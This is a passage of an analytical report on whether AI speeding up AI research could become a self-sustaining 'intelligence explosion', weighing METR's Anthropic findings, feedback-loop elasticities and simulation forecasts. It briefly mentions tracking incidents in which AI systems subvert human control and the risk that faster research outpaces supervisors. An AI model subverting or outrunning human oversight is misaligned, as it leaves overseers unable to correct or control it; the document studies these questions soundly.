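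McCandlish also said that many of METR's conclusions match his own, and that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research but "it's hard to say exactly how much". He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the following weeks. A second analysis of the same data would be useful if it included the numbers METR could not publish.

METR also disclosed some limits on its independence. Halfway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between safety and capabilities. One member of METR's team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR depends on companies for access, and Bot Mutiny reports that METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect that access.

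Outsiders would depend less on such investigations if AI companies regularly published a few simple figures. OpenAI wants governments to require AI companies to report indicators of how much AI speeds up their research. *AI #196*, by thezvi, reports that OpenAI has also published how the perplexity of its pretrained models has changed over time, and proposed using this to monitor the pace of progress. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of a text. It doesn't reach a maximum as a benchmark score does, so it avoids one of the problems with AECI. But it leaves out everything developers do after pretraining, and unless the company also publishes its training compute, outsiders can't use it to separate the effect of better algorithms from that of larger training runs.

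Researchers have proposed other measures that bear more directly on whether AI is the cause. One is the share of a company's research spending that goes to computing rather than to people, which should rise as AI takes over research work. That share could also rise because the company runs larger experiments, so it would need to report its spending on AI agents separately. Another measure is how researchers divide their time. Data on any shift from programming to choosing experiments could let outsiders replace the assumed one half in Kwa's calculation with a measured value. The proposals also cover incidents in which AI systems subvert human control, because faster research could outpace the people who supervise it.

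These figures would narrow the possible explanations, but they would still be correlations. Anthropic could test causation more directly by giving randomly chosen research teams a new internal model several weeks before the others and comparing how much each group improves the company's algorithms. The comparison would miss any improvement that takes longer than the delay to appear.

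## Is the feedback loop strong enough to sustain itself?

AI could double the pace of progress at a company like Anthropic without starting a self-sustaining acceleration. The acceleration sustains itself only if a 1 percent gain in algorithmic efficiency improves AI researchers enough that their work eventually adds more than another 1 percent. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues combined the available estimates into a rough test of this condition. Their figures imply that a 1 percent gain leads to a further gain of about 0.56 percent, which is too little for the loop to sustain itself. Nobody has measured the inputs well, and the least reliable one, a survey answer about productivity, probably makes the loop look stronger than it is.

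### Once around the loop

Better algorithms make AI models more capable, more capable models add to research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues give each step an elasticity and multiply the three:

r × e × s > 1

Here s is the percentage rise in capability when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1 percent, e is the percentage rise in research effort when capability rises by 1 percent, and r is the returns to research. Their product is the strength of the loop. The condition is equivalent to the earlier one, that φ and the elasticity of the AI route add up to more than 1. Subtracting φ from both sides and dividing by 1 − φ turns the sum into the product.

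In Eth and Davidson's simpler case, AI does all the research and the number of AI researchers grows in proportion to efficiency, so e × s is 1 and only r matters. While people still do much of the work, e and s also have to be estimated.

The product form makes the strong assumption that human researchers, AI researchers and experimental compute combine into one quantity, research effort, and that a given amount of effort improves algorithms equally whatever it consists of. This lets Cunningham and colleagues use the record of human research to predict the results of AI research.

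### Measuring the three elasticities

On a steady path, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by that of research effort. To measure the growth of effort, Cunningham and colleagues weight the growth of each input by its share of research spending. Staff numbers and computing power have both roughly tripled each year, so effort has too, whatever the weights. They take the rate of algorithmic progress, also about threefold a year, from Ho and colleagues' 2024 paper. That makes r equal to 1, close to the 0.96 that Ho and Whitfill got from OpenAI's figures.

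To estimate s, they assume that a gain in efficiency raises capability as much as an equal gain in training compute. This lets them use the slope of a line fitted to many models' Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) scores against the logarithm of training compute. The slope is about 6.5, so doubling either compute or efficiency adds about 4.5 points. If the benefit of new algorithms depends on scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found, this slope may describe only the effect of compute. In the extreme formula discussed earlier, s eventually falls to zero.

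Of these, e is the hardest to measure. Most uplift studies compare working with AI to working without it, but e depends on the difference between one model and a slightly better one. Cunningham and colleagues would like a randomised trial that gives researchers models of different capability. METR's pilot with users of Fable 5 and Opus 4.6 came close to this design, but it covered a single task. Cunningham and colleagues therefore leave the value of e open and calculate how large it would have to be for the feedback loop to sustain itself.

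### The calibration

With r at 1 and s at 6.5, the loop sustains itself if e is above 1/6.5, or about 0.15. Capability here is modeled as the exponential of the ECI score, so one extra point must raise research effort by about 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 percent more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues then compare this with what seems to have happened. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when studies had not clearly shown any uplift. Anthropic's staff later reported being four times as productive with Mythos Preview. Dividing ln 4 by 16 gives 0.087, or a productivity gain of about 9 percent per point. The strength of the loop is then 1 × 0.087 × 6.5, or 0.56.

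Under these assumptions, research effort would have had to rise about 12-fold over the same 16 points to reach the threshold for a self-sustaining loop. Even the reported fourfold gain is far below that. The paper doesn't give the 12-fold figure, but it follows from the 15 percent rate, which is logarithmic (16 × 0.154 is roughly ln 12).

The calculation also mixes two models, since the fourfold figure is for Mythos Preview and the 16 points are for Opus 4.8. If Mythos Preview scores higher than Opus 4.8, the gain per point is smaller than 9 percent. In their note for METR, Cunningham and Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" and describe it as a first draft. They say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

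### What if algorithms improve faster?

Threefold progress a year is one of the lower estimates, and it covers only pretraining. The table applies the same formula to the higher estimates. Only the 15 percent in the first row comes from Cunningham and colleagues.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | r | Rise in effort needed per ECI point, with s at 6.5 | The same, with s adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15.4% | 19.3% |
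| 6-fold | 1.6 | 9.4% | 14.9% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7.3% | 13.3% |

With s at 6.5, the tenfold estimate reverses the conclusion, because sustaining the loop would take only 7.3 percent more effort per point, less than the 8.7 percent that Anthropic's poll implies. Anson Ho's estimate for the whole training process is tenfold, so this case is not far-fetched.

However, the slope s can't stay at 6.5 if algorithms improve tenfold a year. The best ECI score rises by about 14 points a year, and the compute for the largest training runs grows about fivefold. If s is 6.5, the extra compute adds 10.5 of those points. That leaves only 3.5 for algorithms, which corresponds to a 1.7-fold gain in efficiency. A tenfold gain fits the 14-point rise only if s is about 3.6. The last column of the table uses the value of s that fits each rate of algorithmic progress, and in every row the loop is too weak to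 sustain itself.

The slope of 6.5 is probably too high, because a line through all the models includes some of the effect of better algorithms in the effect of compute. Even if algorithms supplied all 14 points a year, the threshold would still be about 8 percent per point. Anthropic's fourfold figure would therefore put the loop above the threshold only if algorithms supplied at least nine tenths of the progress.

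The estimate of growth in research effort is also out of date. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference, running models that write code for its own staff, had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues leave this increase out because they don't know what share of research spending it represents. They also note that their estimate of the rate of algorithmic progress dates from 2024, before coding agents used much compute.

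That is a fair defence of an r of 1 for the earlier period. But anyone who uses a newer, faster rate of progress should also use the newer growth in effort. If running AI models takes 5 percent of research spending and their use keeps growing 100-fold every six months, total effort grows about 4.5-fold a year instead of threefold. As a result, r falls from 2.1 to 1.5 in the tenfold case, and the threshold rises from 7 to 10 percent, even with s at 6.5. A 100-fold jump is so far from steady growth that the shortcut for r may not work.

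### Fourfold productivity is not fourfold research effort

Anthropic thinks its staff overestimated their gains. Cunningham and colleagues agree, and use the fourfold figure to show that the feedback loop is too weak to sustain itself even on a generous assumption. Thomas Kwa and Ryan Greenblatt also estimated smaller gains.

Even a correct figure for staff would overstate the rise in research effort, because research effort also depends on experimental compute. The next table uses these estimates in Cunningham and colleagues' formula, with r = 1 and s = 6.5. It also applies the labour weight of 0.55 from Greenblatt's model of a laboratory.

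| Uplift for staff over 16 ECI points | Loop strength if effort rises as much as uplift | Loop strength if labour has a weight of 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (Anthropic's poll) | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| 2.5 (Kwa) | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| 1.55 (Greenblatt) | 0.18 | 0.10 |

These are averages over more than a year, and the newest models may contribute more per point than earlier ones. Cunningham and colleagues expect e to rise, since the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the first eight points had raised the uplift to only 1.1, the last eight would have raised it to 4, an increase of 16 percent per point. The loop would then be just above the threshold today, even though the average is well below it.

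Some evidence suggests that the latest models contribute more. Anthropic compared research decisions by Claude with those of human researchers. Mythos Preview's decisions were better 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for the Claude models of 2025. Still, doubling every estimate of the loop's strength in the table would raise only the most generous one above 1.

### What companies spend on AI researchers

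Company budgets offer another way to estimate e. A company that minimises its costs spends until the last dollar on each input adds the same amount of research. An input's share of the budget then equals its elasticity. For example, if running AI researchers takes 10 percent of research spending, 1 percent more AI labour raises research effort by 0.1 percent.

A more capable model also counts as more AI labour. Cunningham and colleagues write AI labour as C^γ × K, where C is capability and K is the compute for running AI researchers. The exponent γ measures how much a gain in capability is worth in extra copies of the model. If S is the share of research spending that goes to K, then:

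e = γ × S

The estimate of γ, about 0.15 to 0.3, is derived from a 2023 Epoch AI study of how far extra compute used when answering can replace training compute. At that value, a gain of one ECI point is equivalent to having about 15 to 30 percent more copies. The study is old, and the estimate combines results from different tasks and model generations.

No company has published S, the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers, so Cunningham and colleagues take the calculation no further. Based on their numbers, e would reach 0.15 only if S were about half when γ is 0.3, or all research spending when γ is 0.15. If S were one tenth, the strength of the loop would be only 0.1 to 0.2.

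On this method, OpenAI's 100-fold rise in coding inference makes the loop look stronger, because it increases S and therefore e, but in the calculation of r it makes the loop look weaker, because it shows that effort is growing faster than efficiency data from 2024 can reflect. Cunningham and colleagues list the rise among the best evidence for an acceleration, since a company would be unlikely to buy so much more of something it did not value. However, a company can misjudge how valuable its purchases are.

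The formula also doesn't count the extra copies of a model that the same chips can run when algorithms improve. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues add this effect as a separate loop, which can push the total past the threshold when the main loop falls short. By the same rough arithmetic, S needs to be only about a third to a half if the number of copies rises in proportion to efficiency.

They think this extra loop is currently weak, because the agents in METR's NanoGPT study made almost no further progress after the first few thousand dollars. Naam, in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, agrees that extra copies bring sharply diminishing returns. He argues that running many agents in parallel solves more problems in a given time but doesn't help much with hard ones. If he is right, C^γ × K gives extra copies too much weight.

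### Is the loop five to ten times too weak?

Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction writer, expects AI to keep improving very fast, but he estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. In terms of the condition above, this puts the loop's current strength between 0.1 and 0.2, whereas Cunningham and colleagues' figures give 0.56.

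Two figures that Naam cites produce almost exactly this range when they replace the fourfold uplift in Cunningham and colleagues' formula, though he may have reached his estimate in another way. One is from OpenAI, where researchers each ran only 1.6 times as many experiments as their 2025 average, even though their use of tokens, the units of text that models read and write, rose 124-fold per person and engineers wrote about seven times as much code. If the number of experiments measures research effort, a 1.6-fold rise over 16 ECI points gives a strength of 0.19. OpenAI's version of the index rises by about 16 points a year, which roughly matches the period over which experiments increased.

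The other figure comes from Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview. Anthropic estimated that AI would double its overall progress only if the productivity uplift were roughly ten times the reported fourfold gain. If progress is a power function of uplift, a fourfold uplift makes progress about 1.3 times as fast. Over 16 points, that gives a strength of 0.11.

This reconstruction keeps r at 1 and s at 6.5, so the whole disagreement comes from e. Cunningham and colleagues' figure comes from treating a survey answer about staff productivity as if it were research effort. Naam discounts tokens, code and reported productivity because gains shrink at each step between an engineer's output and a better model.

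OpenAI also spent more on compute per researcher, which could explain part of the 1.6-fold rise in experiments. But AI might also help researchers choose better experiments, which a count would miss. Anthropic's estimate measures progress more directly, but it includes progress from larger training runs, so it understates AI's effect on algorithms alone.

Naam's range still fits the evidence on uplift better than 0.56 does. It covers both Kwa's and Greenblatt's estimates when labour has a weight of 0.55. METR's later figures for Anthropic, which imply that AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast, are also closer to Naam's numbers than to a fourfold gain. But these estimates are all averages since 2025, so they can't rule out a much stronger effect from the newest models.

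### Acceleration in only some abilities

Even if the feedback loop's strength is above 1, AI might not improve faster at everything. Cunningham and colleagues divide capability into a narrow part, which helps improve algorithms, and a broad part, which raises economic output. Only narrow capability feeds back into research, so algorithms could improve faster and faster while broad capability grows slowly.

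Faster algorithmic progress accelerates broad capability only if the capability gained from each improvement doesn't shrink too quickly. Suppose the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency rises by 15 percent each time efficiency doubles, but the broad benefit of a 1 percent gain in efficiency shrinks by 20 percent. With each doubling, broad capability then grows at 1.15 × 0.8, or 0.92, times its previous rate, so its growth slows even though algorithmic progress is accelerating.

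Acceleration could stay narrow if broad abilities depend on data that algorithms can't replace, such as long experience of a particular job. Cunningham and colleagues expect any acceleration in the near term to be mainly narrow. But narrow progress could spread. An AI system used only to raise benchmark scores might find an algorithm that learns from far fewer examples, which would help in almost every area.

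AI may also be good at improving only some of the algorithms that training needs, as in the earlier example where it could improve just one of two parts that each used half of the compute. The elasticity of overall efficiency with respect to that part's efficiency equals the part's share of the compute, which starts at 0.5. Once AI has made the part nine times as efficient, the part uses only a tenth of the compute, so the elasticity falls to 0.1.

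The loop's strength falls in proportion to the share of compute used by the part of the process that AI can improve. If the strength starts at 1.5, it reaches 1 when AI has made that part twice as efficient, because the part's share of compute has fallen from a half to a third. Overall efficiency has risen by only a third at that point. The growth spurt then ends unless AI learns to improve the rest of the process.

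Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with work whose results are easy to check, such as making finished models run faster, and least with designing new architectures. They suggest recording which kinds of algorithm AI improves most. If the gains were mostly in a few well-understood steps, an acceleration would probably be short.

### Loops that run through money

All of these calculations keep the supply of chips fixed, so they leave out the feedback through revenue. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, an April 2026 working paper by Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, gives the condition for a larger system that includes this feedback. Cunningham and colleagues use that condition.

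The larger system has several stocks that build up over time: algorithmic efficiency, data, and compute for training, experiments and running AI researchers. An increase in one can speed up the growth of the others. Davidson and his co-authors put these effects in a matrix and calculate its dominant eigenvalue, which measures how strongly the stocks reinforce one another. Growth accelerates if the eigenvalue is above 1. This means that increasing all the stocks by 1 percent, or in whatever proportions the system settles into, must raise the amounts added to them by more than 1 percent. Several loops that are each too weak to sustain an acceleration alone can therefore sustain one together.

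Cunningham and colleagues simplify the condition to a sum of three loops. The first is the research loop they calibrated. In the second, capability raises income, which pays for training compute and data that raise capability directly. In the third, the income pays for experiments and AI researchers that improve the algorithms.

They have not calibrated the sum, but a rough version needs only one more number, the percentage rise in income for each ECI point, y. If computing makes up two thirds of research spending and data plays no part, the condition is:

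0.56 + 6.5 × y + 6.5 × 2/3 × y > 1

The sum exceeds 1 when y is above about 0.04, so each point has to raise income by only about 4 percent. This is much lower than the 15 percent rise needed in research effort, because extra income pays for compute as well as research.

The answer then depends on whose income is counted. AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, or grown about 8 percent for each one-point rise in ECI, so a single company might already meet the condition. But revenue also grows because companies find new customers for existing models, and investors still fund much of the companies' spending. A single company can also buy more chips without raising their price much, but the whole industry cannot.

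For the economy as a whole, the loop looks extremely weak. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten said that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives surveyed expected AI to raise output by 0.8 percent over the next three years. If the ECI kept rising by 14 points a year, this gain would be about 0.02 percent per point, or one two-hundredth of the required amount. Local opposition can slow the loop further. It led to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026.

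Growing budgets may also explain recent progress. METR found that the pace of progress at Anthropic had doubled, but *Iron Makes Iron* mentions sceptics who point out that the company's spending on compute has grown even faster. METR is confident that training compute did not cause the speedup, but experimental compute still could have.

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* considers what would happen if AI also designed better chips and eventually produced them. Either could make up for a software loop that is too weak by itself. Forethought thinks that AI improving both software and chip design would more likely than not lead to accelerating progress, and would very likely do so eventually if AI also produced the chips. These loops take longer because making new chips and building factories takes time.

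### The effect of delays

In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) separates the strength of a loop from its delay, the time between an improvement in AI and its effect on later research. For the loop to sustain itself, the gain that AI brings to research has to outweigh the rate at which research gets harder, a condition similar to Cunningham and colleagues'. Only gains that survive testing, review and training of the next model count, so a company that can't check its AI systems' ideas quickly has a weaker loop.

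The delay limits how fast small improvements grow from one development cycle to the next, but not whether they grow. With a strength R above 1 and a delay of τ years, the effect of an improvement can grow at a rate of at most ln(R)/τ a year, even if research is almost instantaneous. Burtsev uses half a year as a plausible delay. The effect would then take at least 1.9 years to double at a strength of 1.2, and at least six months at a strength of 2.

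A loop whose strength had only just passed the threshold of 1 would be hard to distinguish from ordinary progress. Fast progress doesn't prove that the loop is strong either, because in Burtsev's basic model, more staff or compute speeds up progress without changing the loop's strength. The strength can also fall below 1 again as research gets harder, which would end the acceleration but preserve the gains already made.

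Estimates for a single company may miss part of the loop, because companies learn from one another. Suppose two similar companies each have an internal loop strength of 0.7, and each gains another 0.4 from the other's improvements. Neither could sustain an acceleration alone, but together they have a strength of 1.1, which is enough. Companies learn more from each other when they publish their research than when they keep it secret.

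Delays matter most for the claim that capability could become infinite in finite time. In the Jones equation, any fixed exponent above 1 leads to that result, because each improvement immediately helps produce the next. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that, with delays, this can't happen unless the time needed to complete each cycle also shrinks rapidly towards zero. Otherwise, progress can still be faster than exponential, but capability stays finite. If each cycle includes months of training on a fixed stock of chips, AI researchers would have to shorten the training as well as find better ideas.

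## How large an acceleration do the simulation models project?

A threshold such as r > 1 only separates progress that speeds up from progress that slows down. To estimate how fast progress would become and when it would level off, researchers use simulations. They write equations for how AI improves and give each uncertain number a range. A computer then draws one value from each range, calculates the resulting progress, and repeats this many times. If 60 percent of the runs fit three years of progress into one, the researchers report a probability of 60 percent. That figure describes the ranges they chose, since nobody has observed such an acceleration.

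### From partial to full automation

Much of the later work builds on the model in Davidson (2023), *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*. Davidson asked how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to all of them. In the model, progress depends on effective compute, which is spending on the largest training run multiplied by the computation each dollar buys and by algorithmic efficiency. Davidson guessed that full automation needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as 20 percent automation, though he found anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible.

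In a simple calculation with no help from AI, effective compute grows about threefold a year and crosses that gap in eight years. Modelling human investment more carefully, with more bottlenecks, lengthens this to 12 years. Davidson then let AI gradually take over tasks in software research, chip research and the wider economy, while the tasks left to people still slowed progress. This shortened the time to five years. When he allowed for uncertainty in all the inputs, the median was 2.9 years, and 80 percent of the runs fell between 0.8 and 12.5 years.

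Davidson's model gave a median date of 2043 for AI able to do all cognitive tasks, which already looks late. According to the *AI Futures Model* (2025) by the AI Futures Project, which also wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, compute and algorithms have both improved faster than Davidson expected. With newer data, his model gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

### After full automation

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (August 2025), Davidson and Houlden model the next stage. Their scenario starts when AI has just replaced each human researcher at a company with 30 equally capable AI researchers that think 30 times as fast. The company's supply of chips stays fixed, and nobody pauses the work to check that it is safe. The results depend mainly on three parameters.

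The first is the initial speed-up, or how much faster software improves once the AI researchers start work. Five human researchers estimated that overall progress would be 2 to 20 times faster, with an average of 5. Davidson and Houlden doubled that average to 10 for software, because they assume that software supplies half of all progress. Other methods gave 15, 21 and 28. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of 8, with a range from 2 to 32, partly because weaker AI systems would already have found the easiest improvements.

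For the second parameter, r, they started from the estimate of 1.4 for image recognition, raised it to 4 to account for new capabilities and improvements after pretraining, and then reduced it to 1.2, mainly because the chips are fixed and ideas will have become harder to find. Their range is 0.4 to 3.6.

The last is the distance to the limits of software. Davidson and Houlden assume that training the first fully automated researcher takes about 10^28 operations, 10,000 times their estimate for a human lifetime of learning. They then list ways to learn more efficiently than a person. For example, the brain may see far too little data for its size, and they think correcting this could improve efficiency by a factor of anywhere from 10 to 100,000. In total, they allow for 6 to 16 further factors of ten, or 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent rate. They say this estimate involves a fair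 amount of guesswork.

When every parameter takes its median value, software that had been doubling every three months improves eight times as fast, so the first doubling takes 11.4 days. A doubling is any improvement as useful as having twice as many AI researchers. The median limit is 11 years of overall progress away, and each year counts as eight doublings, so the limit is 88 doublings away. Davidson and Houlden reduce r by the same amount with each doubling, so that it reaches zero at the limit. Each doubling then takes 2^(p × (1/r − 1)) times as long as the one before. The exponent p measures how much faster research goes when more AI researchers work at once, and its median is 0.3.

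| Doubling | r | Length | Time since automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.20 | 11.4 days | 11 days |
| 8th | 1.10 | 9.4 days | 82 days |
| 16th | 1.00 | 8.6 days | 153 days |
| 24th | 0.89 | 9.4 days | 224 days |
| 35th | 0.74 | 15.8 days | 357 days |

Progress speeds up for five months, peaks at a third above its starting pace and then slows. The first year produces about 4.4 years of progress, compared with 4.0 if the pace had stayed at its initial level, so in this run the feedback loop adds very little to the initial jump.

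The next table shows the same equations' first-year results when one parameter moves to the end of its range and the others stay at their medians.

| Parameter | Range | Years of progress at the low end | At the high end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns to research, r | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.0 | 11 |
| Initial speed-up | 2 to 32 | 1.1 | 6.7 |
| Distance to the limits, in years | 6 to 16 | 3.4 | 5.2 |
| Effect of parallel researchers, p | 0.15 to 0.6 | 4.3 | 4.5 |

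The returns to research matter most. With r at 3.6, software reaches the limit in about eight months, so how far it improves depends only on the assumed distance to the limit. That distance matters much less in the other runs, because progress slows long before software reaches the limit.

Across all the runs, Davidson and Houlden put the probability of more than three years of progress in under a year at about 60 percent, and of more than ten years at about 20 percent. They think a thirtyfold speed-up over a whole year would need a major change in how AI works. Adding the time needed to retrain models barely changed the results. In another version, AI speeds up research gradually for five years before full automation, and the probability of ten years of progress in one rises to 32 percent, probably because that version also starts with a higher r and more room for improvement.

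The 60 percent is not the probability that the loop sustains itself. With an initial speed-up of 32 and an r of 0.8, progress slows from the first doubling, but the first year still brings about three and a half years of progress. About 60 percent of the chosen range for r also lies above 1, where the loop does sustain itself, but the match is a coincidence.

### From time horizons and uplift to research speed

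Unlike Davidson and Houlden, the AI Futures Project models when full automation will arrive as well as what follows. In the December 2025 version, the modellers extrapolate METR's time horizon trend and guess how long a horizon an AI system needs before it can replace a company's entire coding staff, which they call an automated coder. That guess determines how much effective compute the system requires. As AI approaches that level, researchers can program their experiments faster, but a limited supply of chips reduces the benefit.

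The model treats "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them, separately. Better taste makes each experiment more valuable, so it can speed up progress even when chips are scarce. To estimate how quickly taste improves, the modellers looked at how fast AI has passed through the human range on other measures. With the median settings of Eli Lifland, one of the modellers, each doubling of research speed takes 20 percent longer than the last, so taste alone cannot sustain an acceleration. In 38 percent of the runs, though, the doublings get shorter. The model gives a 26 percent chance that AI goes from automated coding to superintelligence within a year. Lifland raised this to 30 percent for reasons outside the model, such as the automation of chip production.

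The projected date of the automated coder depends heavily on how the horizon grows. Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the modellers, assumed that each doubling of the horizon gets easier. When he assumed steady exponential growth instead, the date moved five years later, to 2034. It's also unclear how long a horizon an automated coder would need. Kokotajlo mentions both one month and 100 years as possibilities.

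The group's earlier model, published with *AI 2027*, shows how much hidden assumptions can matter. With Lifland's median settings, it projected a similar milestone for January 2027, while the new model projects it for December 2031. About two years of that five-year difference come from AI speeding up research less in the new model before coding is fully automated. The old model implicitly assumed that research doesn't get harder, and a bug made it miscalculate the speed-up from intermediate systems.

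In 2026 the forecasts moved earlier again. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. Later in the year, the AI Futures Project made coding uplift its preferred starting point instead of the time horizon. In the simple form of this method, uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate:

time needed = doubling time × log₂((final uplift − 1) / (present uplift − 1))

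Kokotajlo estimates a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a final uplift of 20. On these estimates, reaching the final uplift takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The table shows how that time changes with the present uplift and the doubling time.

| Present coding uplift | Doubling every 3.5 months | Every 5 months | Every 10 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 23 months | 33 months | 66 months |
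| 2 | 15 months | 21 months | 42 months |
| 4 | 9 months | 13 months | 27 months |

The evidence for the doubling time is weak. Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of 1.25 with one model and, seven months later, 4 with another, which implies a doubling time of about two months. But the first figure is a median for some of the heaviest users of Claude Code, and the second is an average for technical staff in general. The modellers lengthened the estimate to 3.5 months because the second model was unusually capable, and Kokotajlo lengthened it further because researchers he trusts believed uplift was growing more slowly.

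The group also tried a version based on AI companies' revenue. All three versions gave similar dates, which the modellers found somewhat encouraging. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people chose the parameters for all three versions, which share most of their equations. The group concedes that it may have been unconsciously biased towards its existing views. The model now also includes the time it takes to train a new system before the company can benefit from better algorithms, which slowed the projected acceleration.

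### A model with eight parameters

The AI Futures model has 33 parameters. Thomas Kwa reduced them to eight in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), and dropped the time horizon because he thought the results depended on it too much. His research equation is:

dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

S is algorithmic efficiency, L is human labour, C is compute and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. People do only the remaining tasks, so an f of 50 percent doubles the effect of their labour, and an f of 99 percent multiplies it by 100. Kwa assumed that AI could do 25 to 50 percent of the tasks in January 2026, which implies that it multiplied the effect of human labour by 1.33 to 2. Like his other parameters, this range is an educated guess.

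The automated share f rises with effective compute along an S-shaped curve that never reaches 100 percent. The odds of automation, f / (1 − f), grow as a power of effective compute. In the middle of Kwa's ranges, f starts at 37.5 percent, so reaching 99 percent means raising the odds from 0.6 to 99, which takes about two million times as much effective compute. In the model, efficiency grows fivefold a year and compute 2.6-fold, so effective compute grows 13-fold a year. At a constant rate, the increase would take 5.7 years. Compute growth slows after 2029 in Kwa's model, and his median date for 99 percent automation is in the second half of 2032 or slightly earlier.

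Most runs produce between 300 and 3,000 times today's research output by 2035. Automation accounts for little of that increase. Kwa gives labour a low weight, with an α of about 0.2 in the middle of his ranges, so 100 times the labour raises output only about 2.6-fold, while ten times the compute raises it almost fivefold. METR's note deliberately leaves out superhuman research taste and full automation, so its equations cannot produce a self-sustaining acceleration. The progress they project comes from growing inputs rather than a software intelligence explosion.

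Evidence since February doesn't clearly favour a faster or slower path. Using the middle of Kwa's ranges, the model projects an uplift of about 1.8 in the second quarter of 2026. Kwa (2026) later estimated the uplift of Anthropic's researchers at about 2.5, a level the model doesn't project until around January 2027. Ryan Greenblatt's guess of 1.55 is below the projected 1.8. All these figures concern one leading company, so they may overstate uplift elsewhere.

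### What forecasters expected

Forecasters can also give probabilities directly, without choosing equations. In August 2025, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute published a pilot survey of eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. Participants estimated the probability that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018, which would be a threefold acceleration. The experts' median was 20 percent and the superforecasters' was 8 percent.

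The forecasters' answers may be consistent with Davidson and Houlden's 60 percent, which assumes that AI has already automated all research. If full automation had a one-in-three chance of arriving in time and then a 60 percent chance of tripling the pace of progress, the combined probability would be 20 percent. The forecasters also counted growth in physical compute, which the simulation holds fixed.

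METR also asked how particular results would change the forecasts. If AI outperformed people on month-long, open-ended research projects by 2027, the superforecasters' median would rise to 18 percent, while the experts' would hardly change. If a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the experts' median would rise above 50 percent, but some superforecasters would remain much more sceptical. The medians could easily change in a larger survey, because there were so few participants and some answers differed by several orders of magnitude.

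Evidence since then makes a threefold acceleration look more likely than the forecasters thought. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose 90 percent faster after April 2024 than in the two years before. METR later estimated Anthropic's progress since October 2025 at 1.9 times its earlier pace, or 1.4 times when the comparison includes all developers. Multiplying the earlier speedup by each of METR's estimates gives roughly 2.7 to 3.6 times the pace before April 2024. If index points are proportional to the logarithm of effective compute, as the AI Futures Project assumes, the pace may already be close to the forecasters' threshold.

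But it would have to last two years and begin before 2027. The 2022 to 2024 baseline for the index is also shorter than the one in the question. Most importantly, AI probably didn't cause the acceleration of 2024, so a threefold rise would not necessarily confirm the models of automated research.

METR's Anthropic estimate bears more directly on Davidson and Houlden's initial speed-up. If AI alone made overall progress 1.7 times as fast, and software accounts for half of progress, software must be improving about 2.4 times as fast as it would without AI. People still do much of the research, so if METR's very uncertain estimate is roughly right, the bottom of Davidson and Houlden's range for full automation, a speed-up of 2, looks too low.

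Some forecasters have revised their estimates because of what AI can now do. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 at just under 30 percent, up from about 15. Its author calls these guesses unstable.

### Shared assumptions and few tests

The ranges for r and the distance to the limits come largely from judgement. Simulation can make these guesses look more precise than they are, but the resulting distribution can be no better founded than the ranges. Davidson and Houlden call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and advise readers to take at most one significant figure seriously.

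They also draw each parameter independently, although some of the errors are probably related. For example, the initial speed-up and r should both be lower if a shortage of experimental compute is worse than they think, and higher if it is milder. Independent draws too often pair a high value of one with a low value of the other, which understates the probability of very small and very large accelerations. The AI Futures Project links some of its parameters for this reason.

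The models could all be wrong in the same way because they share assumptions. They all use versions of the Jones equation, which comes from the study of whole economies and may not fit automated research. Davidson and Houlden assume an elasticity of substitution of 1 between research labour and compute, as does Kwa, and the AI Futures model sets it slightly below 1. If the true value is far below 1, all three models overstate how much a large number of AI researchers could do with a limited supply of chips.

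Later data have tested these models' inputs more than their feedback loops. Davidson's 2023 dates moved earlier mainly because compute and algorithms improved faster than he had assumed. The AI Futures Project estimates that AI has advanced at about 70 to 90 percent of the pace in *AI 2027*, but a scenario can get the pace roughly right for the wrong reasons. Kwa would like to test his model on data from before 2026 but thinks this is probably impossible, because AI automated so little research before 2025. Kokotajlo wants a high-quality study of coding uplift every six months. These studies would show whether uplift grows as the models project, but researchers would still have to measure how much of it leads to better algorithms.
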